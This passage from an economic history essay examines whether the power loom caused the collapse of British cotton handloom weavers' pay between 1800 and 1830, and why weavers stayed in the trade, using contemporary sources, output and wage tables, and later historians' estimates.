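Chapman adds some reasons that would apply to almost any new machine. At first, workers were worth less than their wages because they were inexperienced and sometimes resentful, and the most able might refuse to come. Handloom weavers also broke power looms at Westhoughton, Middleton and elsewhere, and blamed machinery for distress that Baines attributed to wartime trade restrictions.

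The cost of power seems to have mattered less. Nearly all the first power looms ran on steam. *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power*, a study of engines between 1800 and 1870, finds that water remained cheaper than steam throughout that period, and that even the most efficient steam engines cost a little under £15 per horsepower a year to run in the 1840s. But the number of power looms had already grown about fortyfold by 1833, before steam became that cheap, so expensive power cannot have been the main limit on their spread.

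#### Fine and fancy cloth

The power loom also spread from one kind of cloth to the next. In Oldham, handloom weavers began to feel its effects in 1818 or 1820. Some responded by weaving "splits", two or three narrow pieces side by side, and then cutting them apart. The diarist Rowbottom described this in 1824, but the next year he wrote that factories wove everything that power looms could weave. Bolton, by contrast, still had only 1,466 power looms in 1834.

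Customers liked the evenness of power-loom cloth so much that, according to Chapman, dishonest manufacturers stamped "power-loom" on pieces woven by hand. Delicate yarn, complicated patterns and short orders protected the hand weaver. Cunningham reports in *The Industrial Revolution* that people in 1840 doubted the power loom could spread to fabrics that sold in small quantities or changed quickly with fashion, such as Paisley shawls. Power looms could not weave the full range of Lancashire cottons until about 1860, when handloom weavers almost disappear from Wood's figures.

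### The growing speed advantage

Allen estimates that a worker minding two power looms of 1803 made 70 picks a minute, barely more than the 65 a good hand weaver made.

Baines obtained later figures from a manufacturer. They all refer to similar pieces of shirting:

| Weaver | Looms | Pieces per week | Multiple of the hand weaver's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good hand weaver, aged 25–30 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
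| Power-loom weaver in 1823, aged about 15 | 2 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Power-loom weaver in 1826, aged about 15 | 2 | 12 (some wove 15) | 6 (7.5) |
| Power-loom weaver in 1833, aged 15–20, with a girl of about 12 | 4 | 18 (some wove 20) | 9 (10) |

The advantage of 7½ to 1 that historians often quote is for the fastest power-loom weavers of 1826, each of whom minded two looms. It is probably also the source of David Landes's figure of fifteen to one. In the passage that Acemoglu and Johnson quote, which draws on Baines, Landes gives the machine an advantage of 7½ to 1 and then doubles it for a boy with two looms, but the 7½ already includes both looms. In Baines, fifteen is the number of pieces that a weaver with two power looms wove in a week, compared with two for a hand weaver.

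The ninefold advantage of 1833 needs a similar correction because two people achieved it, each producing 4.5 times as much as the hand weaver. Output per loom had fallen from six pieces a week in 1826 to four and a half, presumably because a stopped loom stood idle longer when one weaver had four to look after.

These figures also show that power looms overtook handlooms in output long before they did in number. Guest reckoned that an average handloom wove 0.8 pieces of shirting a week. If every loom in Britain had been weaving shirting, power looms would have produced about a fifth of the cloth in 1820 and roughly 70% in 1833, whether there were 213,000 or 250,000 handloom weavers that year. Many handlooms were making finer cloth, which took longer to weave and sold for more, so their share of the industry's sales must have been larger than their share of output in this estimate. By 1833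 power looms were probably weaving most of the plain cotton cloth in Britain, though there were still more than four-fifths as many handloom weavers as in 1820.

### Wages as a spur and a brake

A machine that replaces labour is worth more when labour is expensive. Allen (2018) says in *Spinning their Wheels* that his work on weaving showed that handloom weavers' wages, relative to the cost of machinery, drove the perfection of the power loom. Manufacturers could save even more by replacing well-paid men with low-paid women.

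The origin of the power loom fits this explanation fairly well. Cartwright started work on it after some Manchester men told him in 1784 that the new mills would spin more yarn than anyone could find workers to weave. Radcliffe and Horrocks took out their main patents between 1803 and 1805, when weavers' pay was still high. But Radcliffe worried mainly about yarn exports, so wages were not the only motive.

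*Spinning their Wheels* is a reply to Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider, who dispute Allen's wider theory that high wages led to the mechanisation of spinning. They find that hand spinners earned very little, and Allen answers that most worked part-time. This dispute does not settle the question for weaving, where the evidence of high pay around 1800 is much stronger.

Falling pay for weavers weakened the incentive to adopt the power loom. In *The Industrial Revolution*, Cunningham says that around 1813 hand weaving had become so cheap that most manufacturers had little reason to risk money and unpopularity on costly machinery.

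The table gives rough estimates of how much a manufacturer saved on labour by using one power loom for a week, to show how strong this effect could be. The estimates assume that a hand weaver wove two pieces a week for the weekly pay in Wood's series, and that a minder looked after two looms and earned 120d. a week, close to the average for factory workers. The first row uses Allen's estimate of the loom's speed, and the others use Baines's output figures.

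| Loom and pay | Pieces per loom | Hand weaver's pay per piece | Hand labour replaced | Minder's pay per loom | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loom of 1803, pay of 1806 | 1.6 | 120d. | 192d. | 60d. | 132d. |
| Loom of 1823, pay of 1820 | 3.5 | 49.5d. | 173d. | 60d. | 113d. |
| Loom of 1826, pay of 1830 | 6.0 | 37.5d. | 225d. | 60d. | 165d. |

The manufacturer had to pay for the loom, the building, the power and the dressing out of this saving. The loom of 1823 wove more than twice as much as that of 1803, yet it saved slightly less because hand weavers' pay had fallen so far. If they had still been earning 240d. a week, the 1823 loom would have saved 360d. By 1826 the machine had improved enough to outweigh the fall in pay, which helps to explain why manufacturers kept buying it.

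The saving in the first row may be too high, since 240d. is probably more than weavers of plain cloth earned in 1806. If they earned 190d. a week, the saving would have been 92d. Even from that lower figure, the saving per loom rose by less than a quarter by the early 1820s, while output per loom more than doubled.

The assistant commissioner Jelinger Symons, quoted in *The Industrial Revolution*, wrote in 1839 that many fabrics were still woven by hand only because wages were so low, although power looms could make them. These seem to have included the cheap blue and white stripes and checks that Scottish weavers made for export.

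## How much of the fall the power loom caused

By 1820 the weekly earnings of British cotton handloom weavers had fallen 59% from their 1806 level. Factories then employed about 11,000 weavers, about 4% of the total, while 240,000 worked at handlooms. The timing objection to blaming the power loom is that earnings had already fallen this far when factories seem to have employed too few weavers to cause it.

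The figure of 4% understates the power loom's importance, because power looms would have made about a fifth of the cloth if every loom had been weaving shirting. Many handlooms were making finer or patterned goods, so the power looms' share of plain cloth was higher, at about a third if half the handlooms did such work.

The objection is much stronger for earlier years. Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813, and even if they had worked as fast as an 1823 loom, they would have made less than 5% of the cloth. Yet by 1815 weavers' weekly earnings had probably fallen by about 75d. from 240d. in 1806, nearly half of the total fall by 1830.

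Pay was falling even before Wood's figures begin. Average payments for weaving (not weekly wages) fell by 55%, from £5 in September 1802 to £2 5s. in March 1808, according to a parliamentary report of 1808 reprinted in Chapman's *Lancashire Cotton Industry*. The weavers were asking for a minimum wage at the time, so they had reason to measure from the best month. Acemoglu and Johnson themselves say that almost all British cotton was woven on handlooms until at least 1806, so the power loom can have caused very little of this drop.

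### Who blames the machine, and from when

The boldest claim that the power loom caused the fall is in *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, a May 2026 research summary from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative. It says that the power loom spread throughout Britain between 1800 and 1820, and that handloom wages collapsed "as a result". That is too strong for the first half of the period, when there were hardly any power looms.

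In the paper behind the summary, Acemoglu and Johnson are more careful about dates, writing that the collapse in pay coincided with the growing use of power looms in the 1810s. Their best evidence is that cotton factory workers' pay hardly changed between 1806 and 1820, although the number of workers grew by 40%. A general slump in cotton should have hurt factory workers as well as weavers.

The gap in pay between factory workers and handloom weavers shows that the trouble was specific to handloom weaving, but it does not show that the power loom caused it. Most factory workers were spinners, and their employers could sell yarn abroad when British weavers did not want it. The number of machines also limited the number of spinning jobs, while almost anyone could set up a handloom. Overcrowding in handloom weaving would therefore have produced the same gap.

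In *The Industrial Revolution*, Cunningham argues by contrast that machinery cannot explain the weavers' distress around 1813, because the power loom "was still in its infancy", and he attributes the distress to fluctuations in trade. In the same passage he does blame machinery for harm to calico printers, describing how an expensive new printing machine let employers replace skilled men with boys during the same war years.

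Bythell's dates are also evidence against an early role for the power loom. Acemoglu and Johnson cite him as saying that the power loom came into much wider use in the 1820s, and quote him calling the fall in piece rates between the 1790s and the 1830s "spectacular". If both points are right, much of that fall must have happened before most of the power looms were in use.

The historian E. H. Hunt wrote in 1981 that it was "effective mechanization of weaving after 1820 that most decisively forced down wages", a passage Acemoglu and Johnson quote in support of their own account. If "decisively" means that most of the fall came after 1820, Wood's series does not fit the claim well, because about 85% of the loss between 1806 and 1830 had happened by then. Hunt's claim is more convincing if it is about recovery. Oldham weavers' pay had fallen by 1817 and soon regained part of the loss, but after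 the drop of 1826 it kept falling.

### How a few machines could cap everyone's pay

The power loom could lower weavers' pay without replacing many of them. Once a machine makes the same good, its cost per unit sets a cost ceiling, or upper limit, on the price of hand work, because customers will not pay much more for the handmade version.

Here is an invented example. A piece of plain cloth sells for 200d., and a factory then finds a way to make it for 150d., including an ordinary profit:

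| Invented figures, per piece | Before the factory | Price at the factory's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the cloth | 200d. | 150d. |
| Yarn | 100d. | 100d. |
| Manufacturer's costs and income | 20d. | 20d. |
| Left for the hand weaver | 80d. | 30d. |

The price of cloth falls by a quarter, but the weaver's pay falls by more than 60%, because the price of yarn and the manufacturer's costs have not fallen.

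The number of machines needed to do this depends on how quickly factories can add more. Suppose that customers want 10,000 pieces a week and the factories can make 500. If new factories can open within a few months, a merchant who expects cloth to fall to 150d. will not stock up at 200d., and hand weavers will soon feel the pressure even though the factories make only a twentieth of the cloth.

If it takes years to build more factories, customers still have to buy the other 9,500 pieces from hand weavers. The price might then stay near 195d., and the factory owners would make an extra 45d. on each piece. These high profits would encourage people to build more factories, and the price would fall as they opened. The ceiling does not apply to cloth that the machine cannot weave, and it has no effect if hand weavers already accept so little that their cloth sells for less than 150d.

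British conditions before 1815 look more like the slow case. Power looms were still few and unreliable, and merchants had little reason to expect a large increase in factory cloth. By 1820 the number of power looms had been doubling every two or three years, so merchants could reasonably expect more factory cloth.

By Allen's rough estimates, a power loom with a dressing machine, running at 38 picks a minute, earned a 15% return when printer's cloth sold for 279d. a piece, its average price in 1800–14. If handloom weavers had earned only as much as building labourers, the cloth would have sold for 249d. To be profitable at that price, a power loom had to run at about 64 picks a minute, a speed Allen says it did not reach until 1822.

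Faster looms therefore lowered the ceiling by about 30d. a piece between 1803 and 1822. For a weaver making just over two pieces a week, that was about 63d. a week, less than half of the 141d. fall in weekly earnings between 1806 and 1820 in Wood's series. The early power loom could take away the extra pay that weavers earned over labourers, but it could not yet undercut a weaver willing to work for a labourer's wage. Allen estimates that weavers lost that extra pay around 1817, and their earnings continued to fall after that.

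This is not a strict limit. Allen's calculation uses average prices from 1800–14, and the ceiling for coarser cloth may have been lower. An owner who had already built a factory would also keep it running at prices too low to repay the cost of building it. Even so, the fall from 240d. to 99d. by 1820 is difficult to explain by the power loom alone.

In 1819 the Manchester spinner John Kennedy wrote, in a paper that Chapman quotes, that it was "still problematical" whether the labour saved by power looms made up for the cost of power and machinery and the need to keep the looms constantly at work.

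His doubt is consistent with two explanations. Competition from factories may have pushed hand weavers' pay down until the two methods cost about the same, or their pay may have fallen for other reasons and given manufacturers less reason to buy power looms. The first explanation probably held for some plain cloth by then, because manufacturers were still buying power looms even though hand labour had become so cheap.

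### Other reasons for the fall

#### Too many weavers

High pay attracted people to a trade that was easy to learn. A witness in 1808, quoted by Cunningham, said that farm labourers' pay near Bolton had risen from 2s. 4d. a day to at least 3s., because people would not work outdoors if they could get weaving work. Cunningham also quotes the writer Peter Gaskell, who thought that farm labourers who took up weaving were willing to work for less because they were used to lower wages. Master spinners with yarn to spare gave them work, and Gaskell saw this as the start of the weavers' "train of disasters".

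Growth was just as fast in Scotland. Murray (1976), in *A Social History of the Scottish Handloom Weavers, 1790-1850*, cites a contemporary claim that the country had 50,000 weavers in 1803, six times as many as in 1792. The sixfold increase cannot apply to all fibres, because Scotland already had about 47,500 linen weavers in 1790. Murray assumes that most of the recruits went into cotton, and he finds that many of the new cotton weavers had previously woven linen or silk.

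The arrival of new weavers can explain why the high pay of the golden age did not last. As long as weaving paid better than labouring, people had a reason to take it up, and each new weaver made it easier for manufacturers to pay less. But people should have stopped joining the trade once the two jobs paid about the same. Instead, the number of handloom weavers went on rising, from perhaps 200,000 in 1815 to 240,000 in 1820, while their pay fell below a factory worker's.

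Longer hours may account for part of this. Cunningham points out that weavers who worked longer to make up for a cut in the piece rate put more cloth on the market. That pushed the price down again, just as more people joining the trade would have.

Some newcomers also had poor alternatives to weaving. The end of the war in 1815 released large numbers of soldiers and sailors just before the steepest fall in pay, and some may have taken up weaving. It is unclear how many did, but the total number of weavers rose by only about 40,000 over the next five years.

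Irish migrants had even more reason to accept low pay, because wages in Ireland were so low. Cunningham writes that their competition was severe in the cotton districts of western Scotland around 1840. This is better evidence of why Scottish pay stayed low than of why Lancashire pay fell before 1820.

#### War and slumps

The Napoleonic Wars disrupted both cotton supplies and cloth sales. Cotton imports through the Clyde, the main port area for Glasgow's industry, fell by a fifth, from 53,368 bags in 1810 to 42,749 in 1811, according to figures in Murray. Interruptions like this could leave weavers without yarn or customers for months.

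Chapman doubted that the war was enough to explain the weavers' decline, because their situation got worse after it ended. He also noted that bad harvests, heavy taxes and the corn laws, which kept grain expensive, hurt all workers, not just weavers. He thought the collapse of weavers' piece rates must have had an unusual combination of causes.

Peacetime slumps caused much of the fall. The official investigators whom Chapman quotes found that the largest cuts since 1815 came in 1816, 1817, 1826 and 1829. The sharp drops near Colne and Oldham came at about the same times. A slow spread of machines would not by itself produce such sudden falls.

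However, weak demand cannot explain the whole trend. By Chapman's figures, Britain's raw cotton imports grew by about 39% between 1801 and 1811 and by 93% between 1811 and 1821. The second figure probably exaggerates the growth, since 1811 was a bad year, and some of the cotton was exported as yarn. But the industry was clearly expanding in the decade when hand weavers' pay fell fastest.

#### Cheaper cloth and small employers

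Yarn and cloth both became cheaper, but cheaper yarn did not in itself reduce weavers' pay. In Allen's formula, the weaver and the manufacturer share what is left of the price of cloth after paying for the yarn. If yarn and cloth both fall by 50d. a piece, the amount left to share is unchanged. Weavers lost only when the price of cloth fell by more than the price of yarn, which could happen because there was too much cloth, too few customers or a cheaper way of weaving. These causes reduced weavers' pay by lowering the price of cloth, so the fall in cloth prices should not count as a separate cause.

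Small employers made the falls faster. A manufacturer in the putting-out system needed only enough money for yarn and wages, not a factory. In a passage reprinted in the Modern History Sourcebook, Radcliffe recalled that a careful young man could save enough from a few years of weaving to set up as a manufacturer, though few dared to try.

Ainsworth, a Bolton manufacturer, told Parliament in 1808 that people with little or no capital produced cloth that they had to sell at a loss, and that regular manufacturers could not match those prices without lowering wages. In a passage quoted by Cunningham, he said that three, four or five of these newcomers might go bankrupt near Bolton in a year.

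Larger manufacturers had an interest in blaming their smaller rivals, and five bankruptcies a year seem too few to ruin a whole trade. But Hickson, the assistant commissioner, described a similar process in 1840. A weaver who could find no work at the old rate offered to work for less. The lower rate tempted a manufacturer to make cloth that nobody had ordered, and the unsold stock pushed prices down further. In a passage quoted by Cunningham, Hickson wrote that wage cuts began with unemployed weavers and employers "whose capital would otherwise be idle", never with a prosperous manufacturer.

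So small employers helped to turn a slump into a wage cut, but they could only do it because there were weavers without work.

### Comparing cloths, trades and districts

If the power loom was the main cause, pay should have fallen first and furthest for the cloth it could weave. Pay should have held up better for finer cloth, in trades without power looms, and in districts that were slow to adopt them. The ideal test would compare piece rates for the same cloth in several districts that adopted the power loom at different times, but the available comparisons are much rougher.

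#### Plain and fine cloth

Fine cloth offers the best test of the power loom's effect before 1820. Chapman reprints Guest's prices for weaving a piece of 60-reed cambric, a fine cotton that was rarely woven on power looms at the time. The price fell from 31s. 6d. in 1800 to about 22s. in 1810 and 12s. in 1820. This 62% drop is about the same as the fall in average weekly earnings in Wood's series, although the dates differ slightly. Weavers of fine cloth thus lost most of their pay per piece with almost no direct competition from the power loom.

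The power loom could have affected weavers of fine cloth indirectly, if weavers who could no longer make a living from plain cloth moved into fine work. But there were too few power looms for this to explain the fall up to 1810, and the number of handloom weavers was still growing in 1820.

Coarse weaving declined even earlier, before 1800 according to Chapman, who suggests that finer goods had become more fashionable and that people who failed at delicate work fell back on coarse cloth. In 1788 the Oldham diarist Rowbottom recorded a "severe stab" to the fustian trade when many firms failed. Plain weavers were therefore earning less than fine weavers before the power loom could compete with either, so a later pay gap between them does not by itself prove that the machine caused it.

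In April 1826 the *Manchester Guardian*, quoted by the Open University, singled out the extremely low pay of hand weavers who made calico, the cloth that power looms made best. The commissioners whom Chapman cites reported that by about 1839, weavers whose work took both skill and strength, or unusual skill, earned 20s. to 28s. a week. The worst-paid sometimes earned 5s. or 6s. The gap is consistent with the power loom pushing down the pay of plain weavers, but skilled men would have earned more anyway.

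#### Other trades

The woollen trade in the West of England gives some support to the view that the power loom lowered wages. In 1840 Austin, an assistant commissioner, reported on a district there where power looms were still uncommon. Trade had been bad for more than twenty years. One manufacturer said that output had fallen from 200 pieces a week to no more than 100, and Austin thought there were a third more weavers than the trade needed. Yet according to his account, cited in Cunningham, wages had not changed for many years. He feared that they would soon suffer from the power looms in neighbouring Gloucestershire, where wages had already been affected.

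According to Cunningham, low piece rates were not the main trouble for cottage weavers in the West of England cloth trade. A surplus of weavers evidently did not always force pay down, though the comparison with cotton is loose because the two industries had different employers and customs. Stable wages also did not mean that the West of England weavers were comfortable.

Silk and linen are less helpful for measuring the power loom's effect. Both trades were overcrowded with weavers who had come from similar work, as Cunningham describes. Silk weavers also faced the power loom and lost their protection from foreign competition after 1824, so nobody can tell from their experience how much harm each did.

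Murray finds growing poverty among Scottish handloom weavers as a whole between 1790 and 1850, although only just over half of Scotland's working handlooms were weaving cotton in 1838. This suggests that the cotton power loom was not the only cause. At Dunfermline, where nearly all the looms made patterned linen such as damask tablecloths, handlooms increased from 1,000 in 1813 to 3,700 in 1837. Handloom weaving could still grow when it had little competition from machines, but the number of looms does not measure what the weavers earned.

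#### Bolton and Oldham

The power loom was not suited to the goods woven in Bolton, but it had begun to hurt weavers in Oldham by 1820. If it was the main reason for the falls of the 1820s, Oldham's weavers should have done noticeably worse than Bolton's.

Average earnings at Bolton fell by 28% between 1818–25 and 1825–32, and Wood's series suggests that average pay in Oldham fell only slightly more, by roughly 30%, over about the same years. The slump of 1826 may have hit both towns and mattered more than the power loom. Alternatively, the effects of the machine may have spread to Bolton because weavers elsewhere gave up plain cloth and competed for finer work. This second explanation is more plausible for the 1820s than for earlier years, because there were now several times as many power looms, but these figures are not enough to decide between the two.

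### What probably happened in each period

Between about 1800 and 1815, the power loom had very little to do with the fall in pay. Fine cloth lost value along with plain cloth, and the few machines in use could hardly compete with a weaver on ordinary wages. The most likely causes are the war's interruptions and the large number of people who had joined the trade during the boom, with small employers passing each bad spell on to their weavers. On Wood's figures and the rough estimate for 1815, about 45% of the fall in weekly earnings between 1806 and 1830 had happened by 1815.

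Another 40% of the fall came between 1815 and 1820, when the causes are hardest to separate. Slumps brought the biggest pay cuts, and the number of weavers was still growing. By 1820, power looms were probably holding down the price of some plain cottons, especially around Manchester and Stockport, where factories were multiplying. The looms may have made the fall worse, but pay would almost certainly have dropped a long way without them.

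The power loom was probably the main cause of the weavers' continued poverty from the early 1820s. Only about 15% of the fall in their pay up to 1830 came in the 1820s, but that figure understates the loom's effect, because pay might otherwise have risen. Britain's cotton imports grew by 85% between 1821 and 1831, according to Chapman, and rapid growth in the 1780s had made employers compete for hand weavers. In the 1820s, factories took much of the new work instead.

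People at the time blamed both the slump in trade and the power loom. The Select Committee on Emigration wrote in its 1827 report, reprinted as *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers and the state of Industry* (2017), that the growing cotton trade had at first absorbed nearly all the workers whom the power loom displaced. The slump then left them facing "two combined causes": less demand for their cloth and an easier way of making it. The committee agreed with the manufacturers' relief fund that there was little hope that a revival in trade would bring back the weavers' work.

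Power looms also kept improving after each slump had passed. Allen estimates that the best ones ran at about 100 picks a minute by 1836 and 130 after further improvements in 1842, twice the speed of a good hand weaver. Each improvement let factories sell cloth at a lower price, which reduced what hand weavers could earn by making the same cloth.

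## Why weavers stayed in a failing trade

British cotton handloom weavers earned about a fifth less than cotton factory workers in 1820 and more than a third less in 1830. Yet Wood estimated that there were 240,000 handloom weavers in both years. Persistence here means that the number of weavers held up for about a decade after their pay had collapsed.

Some of the weavers working in 1831 had joined the trade since 1820. If a working life at the loom lasted thirty years, and weavers' ages were spread evenly over it, about 8,000 of the 240,000 would have died or given up work each year. The trade would then have needed some 88,000 recruits between 1820 and 1831 to keep its numbers constant. Thirty years is a guess, and Wood's unchanging figure of 240,000 is doubtful. But even if the true number had fallen to 200,000 by 1831, nearly 50,000 people must have taken up weaving after pay had collapsed.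 An explanation must therefore cover why adults did not leave, why newcomers still joined, and why manufacturers still had yarn to give them.

### The value of independence

Some historians think the weavers stayed because they wanted to. David Landes, quoted by Acemoglu and Johnson, attributed the slow decline in their numbers to the "obstinacy and tenacity" of men who would not give up their independence for better-paid work under factory discipline. Eric Hobsbawm thought people who had grown up before the factories found industrial life so intolerable that tens of thousands accepted starvation wages at the handloom instead.

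E. P. Thompson described what weavers stood to lose by moving to a factory. At home the family worked together, ate when it chose, and could talk and sing at the loom. People had once thought of factories as a kind of workhouse for pauper children, and a man who went into one became a "hand". But Thompson also wrote that weavers resisted the power-loom sheds "until poverty broke down all defences", so he too thought their preference for working at home gave way once pay fell far enough.

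Officials and politicians at the time noticed the same attachment. William Hickson reported in 1840, in a passage quoted in *The Industrial Revolution*, that a home weaver could throw down his shuttle and take the rest of the day off, or turn to something that paid better. A factory dismissed a weaver who missed a day without good cause. In a Commons debate of December 1837, recorded in Hansard, Philip Howard MP said that handloom weavers had more liberty than power-loom weavers because they could choose when to work.

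If weavers really had the choice, Wood's figures show roughly how much pay they gave up for their liberty. A handloom weaver earned 25d. a week less than the average factory worker in 1820 and about 45d. less in 1830. While that gap nearly doubled, the liberty itself shrank. John Fielden, the manufacturer and MP who opened the 1837 debate, said that weavers worked twelve to fifteen hours a day. Another member, Hesketh Fleetwood, had seen families working sixteen hours a day in damp places underground. Someone who had to weave for fifteen hours a day to eat could decide little beyond when to begin. A taste for independence should therefore have kept fewer and fewer people at the loom during the 1820s, so it does not explain very well why their number held steady.

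Handloom sheds are a more direct test of the preference, because a weaver could move into one without learning anything new if he accepted fixed hours. Shed weavers earned more than cottage weavers, according to Chapman's *Lancashire Cotton Industry*, and Cunningham says in *The Industrial Revolution* that shed weavers had little to complain of. Yet only about 7% of southern Scotland's handloom weavers worked in sheds around 1840.

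That would be strong evidence for preference if the sheds had places to spare, but employers may not have built many sheds. Hickson thought in 1840 that the practice of gathering cotton handloom weavers into factories was only beginning to spread, which suggests the shortage of places was at least part of the reason.

### The shortage of other work

Acemoglu and Johnson accept that independence mattered to weavers, but they think most had nowhere else to go. No other industry was booming in Lancashire in the first two decades of the nineteenth century, and machines already did most of the spinning. Going back to farming was presumably difficult too, since enclosure had reduced the common land. They cite Bythell's view that people left handloom weaving slowly until factory work of all kinds began to expand in the cotton districts in the 1820s.

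The employment figures support this for the early years. British cotton factories added about 36,000 jobs between 1806 and 1820, when there were around 200,000 handloom weavers, and another 61,000 by 1831. Even if handloom weavers had taken all of those 61,000 jobs, three-quarters of the weavers would still have been weaving by hand.

The Select Committee on Emigration reported in 1827 that most or all ordinary kinds of work had so many workers already that weavers could hardly move into them. The committee wanted money to send weavers to North America, so a lack of work at home helped its case. It was also writing just after a severe slump, when many trades had more workers than they needed. Its finding is good evidence for 1826 and 1827, but weaker for the decade as a whole.

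Ten years later Charles Hindley MP made a more specific complaint in the Commons. People said that weavers should go into the factories, but according to Hindley, weavers applied there "in vain" for themselves and their families and only lost working time. Meanwhile, he said, government agents were arranging contracts for farm labourers to work in the same mills. This was a political speech, and Hindley did not claim to have seen the applications himself. 1837 was also another bad year. Still, if the contracts were as he described, the mills had vacancies and were filling them with farm labourers.

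Weavers could not easily take the farm labourers' places either. Sir Eardley Wilmot, who represented many handloom weavers, told the House that they were quite unfit for agricultural work. He may have exaggerated, since he was asking for help on their behalf, but years of bad food and indoor work would have made heavy labour difficult.

Building work is harder to dismiss as an alternative to weaving. By the middle of the century, according to Allen, Lancashire building labourers earned three to four times as much as hand weavers. Few healthy men would have given up that much pay for the sake of their independence, so most of those still weaving by 1850 were probably too old or weak for a building site, or lived too far from one. The claim that weavers had no alternative at all is still too strong, because in the 1820s the pay gap was smaller and the weavers were younger, so building may have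 been a real option for some of them.

#### Debts, refitting and blacklists

Some weavers could not switch even to another kind of weaving. Chapman writes that advances of money tied some of them permanently to their masters. Others could not spare the few days needed to learn the new work, or the 20s. it cost to refit the loom. Chapman calls the sum trifling, but it was more than three weeks' earnings for an average cotton weaver in 1830. Some weavers did switch, and whole villages went over to linen.

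Trying mill work was also risky. Acemoglu and Johnson cite contemporary reports that factory owners had an understanding not to hire anyone who had left another employer in the area. A weaver who took a mill job and quit because he hated it might then be unable to get work at other mills nearby.

Country weavers had more to give up than town weavers. The 1827 committee described families in hamlets and single houses who leased a few acres at a high rent and paid part of the rent by weaving. For them, leaving the trade could mean leaving the farm as well. But this applied to only a minority if Daniels is right that relatively few Lancashire textile workers farmed.

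### What a mill wage was worth

Factory pay looks more attractive than it was, because many mills were in crowded and unhealthy towns. Brown measured how much extra these mills had to pay as a result. He used a government survey of power-loom weavers' earnings in 1835 that covered 195 factories in Lancashire and West Yorkshire. It gave separate figures for adults (18 and over), teenagers (13 to 17) and younger children.

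He compared pay across these factories using hedonic regressions, which treat a wage as partly a payment for the conditions that come with the job. In outline:

earnings = basic pay for age and skill + extra for high rent + extra for poor sanitation + effects of other conditions

If two mills employ similar workers but one is in a town with higher rents and more disease, the difference in pay is an estimate of how much workers were compensated for those conditions. Brown also accounted for local poor relief, the use of water power and fines for breaking the Factory Acts, which limited children's working hours. As a check, he compared his predictions for Manchester with an 1833 survey of factory children. The predicted and surveyed ratios of younger workers' pay to 18-year-olds' pay were within 10% of each other.

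Mills had to pay power-loom weavers substantially more where rents were high and sanitation was poor, but weavers of average skill got no extra pay for working where mills often broke the Factory Acts. Brown estimates that allowing for the drawbacks of town life removes up to a quarter of the gain in factory workers' living standards by 1850.

Earlier estimates of this compensation vary widely. Brown cites work by the economic historian Jeffrey Williamson that put it at 7% to 10% of labourers' pay in a region including Lancashire, and a revised figure of 30% for the North. The table shows how these estimates would change the average factory wage, assuming that all of it was earned in such towns.

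| Year | Handloom weaver | Factory worker | Factory pay less a 10% premium | Factory pay less a 30% premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 99d. | 124d. | 113d. | 95d. |
| 1830 | 75d. | about 120d. | 109d. | 92d. |

In 1820 a country weaver who moved to a mill town might have gained 14d. a week or nothing, depending on which premium is right. By 1830 he would have gained at least 17d. Poor living conditions could therefore explain much of the reluctance to move around 1820, but much less of it by 1830.

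Brown's study does not estimate how much extra pay workers wanted for accepting factory discipline, because it compares mills with one another and not with cottages. It may also understate the premium that the remaining country weavers would have needed to move to town, since Brown points out that people especially fond of country life would have required more than workers who had already chosen the town. But weavers in Manchester cellars already lived with the town's rents and sanitation, so for them the premium was a reason to go into a mill.

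### Fathers at the loom, daughters at the mill

Even a handloom weaver who was willing to work in a power-loom factory might not have been hired. According to Chapman, the first power-loom weavers in England and Scotland were nearly all women, helped by children. In 1824 the only men were usually the dressers, who stiffened the warps. Chapman thinks this was partly because of the handloom weavers' own attitude, while Allen stresses that women cost less to employ. Both may be right, because a manufacturer had little reason to offer reluctant men more when he could hire women for less.

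Allen's costings for a model mill with 100 power looms show how few other jobs there were. With dressing machines, such a mill needed about 50 weavers, to whom Allen assigns 11s. a week in 1818. It also employed a bookkeeper, an engineer, three mechanics, a watchman, a man to make the paste for the warps, a sweeper and four warehousemen. If men held all twelve of these posts and also ran the four dressing machines, there were 16 men's jobs for every 100 looms, or about 2,300 in Britain in 1820 and 16,000 in 1833. The estimate leaves out overseers, but larger mills would have needed fewer watchmen and bookkeepers per loom.

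Some of these posts paid well. In 1818 the mechanics earned 172d. a week, the watchman 195d. and the warehousemen 114d. But there were far too few of these posts for 240,000 weavers.

The women's wage of 11s., or 132d., was a third more than the average handloom weaver earned in 1820, so it made sense for a household to split up its work. John Lyons's 1989 study of handloom weavers' families in Lancashire, which Acemoglu and Johnson cite, covers how these families responded to falling wages and the women and children who made up most of the early factory workforce.

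A daughter's factory wage could keep an older man at the handloom. In a hypothetical household in 1830, a father and his seventeen-year-old daughter each earn 75d. a week as handloom weavers. She moves to a power loom at 132d., which raises the household's income from 150d. to 207d. The family would lose the father's 75d. if he stopped weaving without finding another job. His earnings alone could no longer support a family, but combined with hers they are enough. Manufacturers could therefore keep finding handloom weavers at rates that would have starved a household with no other income.

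This arrangement lasted only as long as the children lived at home. Hickson, quoted in *The Industrial Revolution*, thought old weavers deserved the most pity. They had waited for better times while the trade declined, and now their children had married and moved away, their sight was failing, and they hardly had the strength to throw the shuttle.

Not every family had someone in a mill. Fielden's petition in 1837 described visits to 876 weaving families in Manchester, where there were plenty of factories. The 3,274 people in these families depended on 1,740 looms, about two to a family, which each brought in less than 4s. a week. But the weavers who organised the petition wanted to show distress, so they had reason to leave out families with a daughter in a mill.

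Families could earn less from very young children's factory work in the later 1830s. According to the report on the 1841 census, reproduced by Vision of Britain, the number of children under 13 in British cotton, wool, silk and flax factories fell from 55,455 in 1835 to 33,566 in 1839, while total employment in those factories rose from 355,373 to 423,626.

Official counts of working children may be inaccurate. *Child labour and industrialization* (You, 2025) linked cotton factories' records to the 1851 census and found that the census had under-reported children's factory employment by a third. The factory figures for the 1830s came from a different source, so the same correction may not apply. If the fall was real, a weaving family increasingly needed a teenager rather than a child of ten to earn a mill wage.

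### Why people still took up weaving

Many recruits probably never decided to enter the trade. A weaver's child grew up helping with the work, and the family already had a spare loom and someone who could teach the child to use it. If there was no mill within walking distance, putting another child to weaving was the easiest way for the family to earn a little more.

Others took up weaving because they had nothing better, among them Irish migrants used to even lower wages. Chapman describes the most alert weavers leaving for other occupations while "almost unemployable labour" came in. He gives no numbers, and his judgement is harsh, but it would explain how the trade could keep its size while its workers became poorer and less productive.

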